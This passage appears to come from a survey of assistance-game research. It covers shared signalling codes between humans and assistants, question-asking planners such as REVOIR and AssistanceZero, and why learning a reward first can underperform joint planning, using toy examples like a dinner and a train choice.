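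Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also argue that an assistant that expects deliberate signals gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This need not contradict Milli and Dragan's theorem, which favors taking people literally when the assistant is unsure, because the theorem compares average rewards, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask whether the human can achieve every goal. An assistant that takes people literally can make some goals unreachable, as in their block-building task.

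### Agreeing on a code in advance

A manual, a short tutorial or an on-screen message can settle which of several equally good codes the pair will use. But the code also has to work for people who never read the manual. Suppose the assistant in the A-or-B game reads action 1 as A and action 2 as B. Users who know the code earn 0.9. Users who don't know it will probably always play action 1, which avoids the penalty, and earn 0.5, as they would without any code. Only users who learned the opposite code from another product do worse, earning −0.1. The code therefore raises average earnings if there are fewer than two users who learned the opposite code for every three who know this one.

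When designers can't expect users to share a code with the assistant, they can choose a policy that doesn't need one. Hu and colleagues' other-play trains such a policy, and Hayler and colleagues use written principles to get one from language models. Both methods give up some of the reward that a shared code would earn.

### Accepting an approximate solution

The 63% guarantee from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues holds if the assistant uses any learning algorithm that keeps up well enough with a changing target. A designer can therefore replace the assistant's algorithm with another of this kind without redesigning the human's.

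AssistanceZero and REVOIR have no such guarantee, so their designers have to rely on tests. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose one train suits people who travel early with a bicycle or late without one, and another train suits everyone else. If all four cases are equally likely, knowing only the time or only the luggage leaves each train equally likely to be the right one. If the right choice earns 1 and each question reduces the reward by 0.1, a planner that looks one question ahead calculates no benefit from asking, so it guesses and earns 0.5 on average. Asking both questions would earn 0.8.

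### Why not learn the reward first?

A simpler approach is to learn a reward function that represents what the human wants, then train an assistant to maximize it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, works roughly like this. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* that a single policy should both learn what the human wants and act on it. The assistant can then consider how its actions will affect what it learns, and how future information could improve its actions.

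Suppose it is 6:00 and the human wants either soup or salad at 7:00, but the assistant can't reach them until 6:30. Both dishes start with the same half hour of chopping and take another half hour to finish. An assistant that has to learn the reward first can't start until 6:30, so dinner is late. An assistant that plans the whole task chops the vegetables, asks at 6:30 and finishes on time. It also asks about salad dressing only if the human chooses salad.

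An assistant in an assistance game can still learn first and act later, so the best assistance policy can't do worse than that approach with the same model of the human. But this guarantee applies only to the best policy, which can be harder to find in a larger set of policies. The PPO assistant in Minecraft, for example, faced the correct assistance game and still ended up building nothing.

*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, by a contributor to the assistive bandit research, makes a broader version of this objection. According to this account, assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models and did not prove very fruitful as theory. Developers instead trained reward models on human preferences, a cruder method in which no human acts alongside the AI.

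Defenders of assistance games can reply that an assistant can outperform the alternatives without reaching the optimum. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that, under one-step planning, getting an answer before acting never lowers the expected reward, ignoring any penalty for asking. This assumes that the assistant's model is right and that it considers the same actions before and after the answer. AssistanceZero falls short of the joint optimum in principle, yet it helped people much more than an assistant trained by imitation.

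The evidence for this reply is still indirect. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with a full system trained on human feedback, because the standard method doesn't suit a two-player game well. The REVOIR experiments test one part of Shah and colleagues' argument more directly. They compared REVOIR with two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty about what the user meant, whether or not the answer would improve the response. With GPT-5.4-mini and only one chance to respond, these methods were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.
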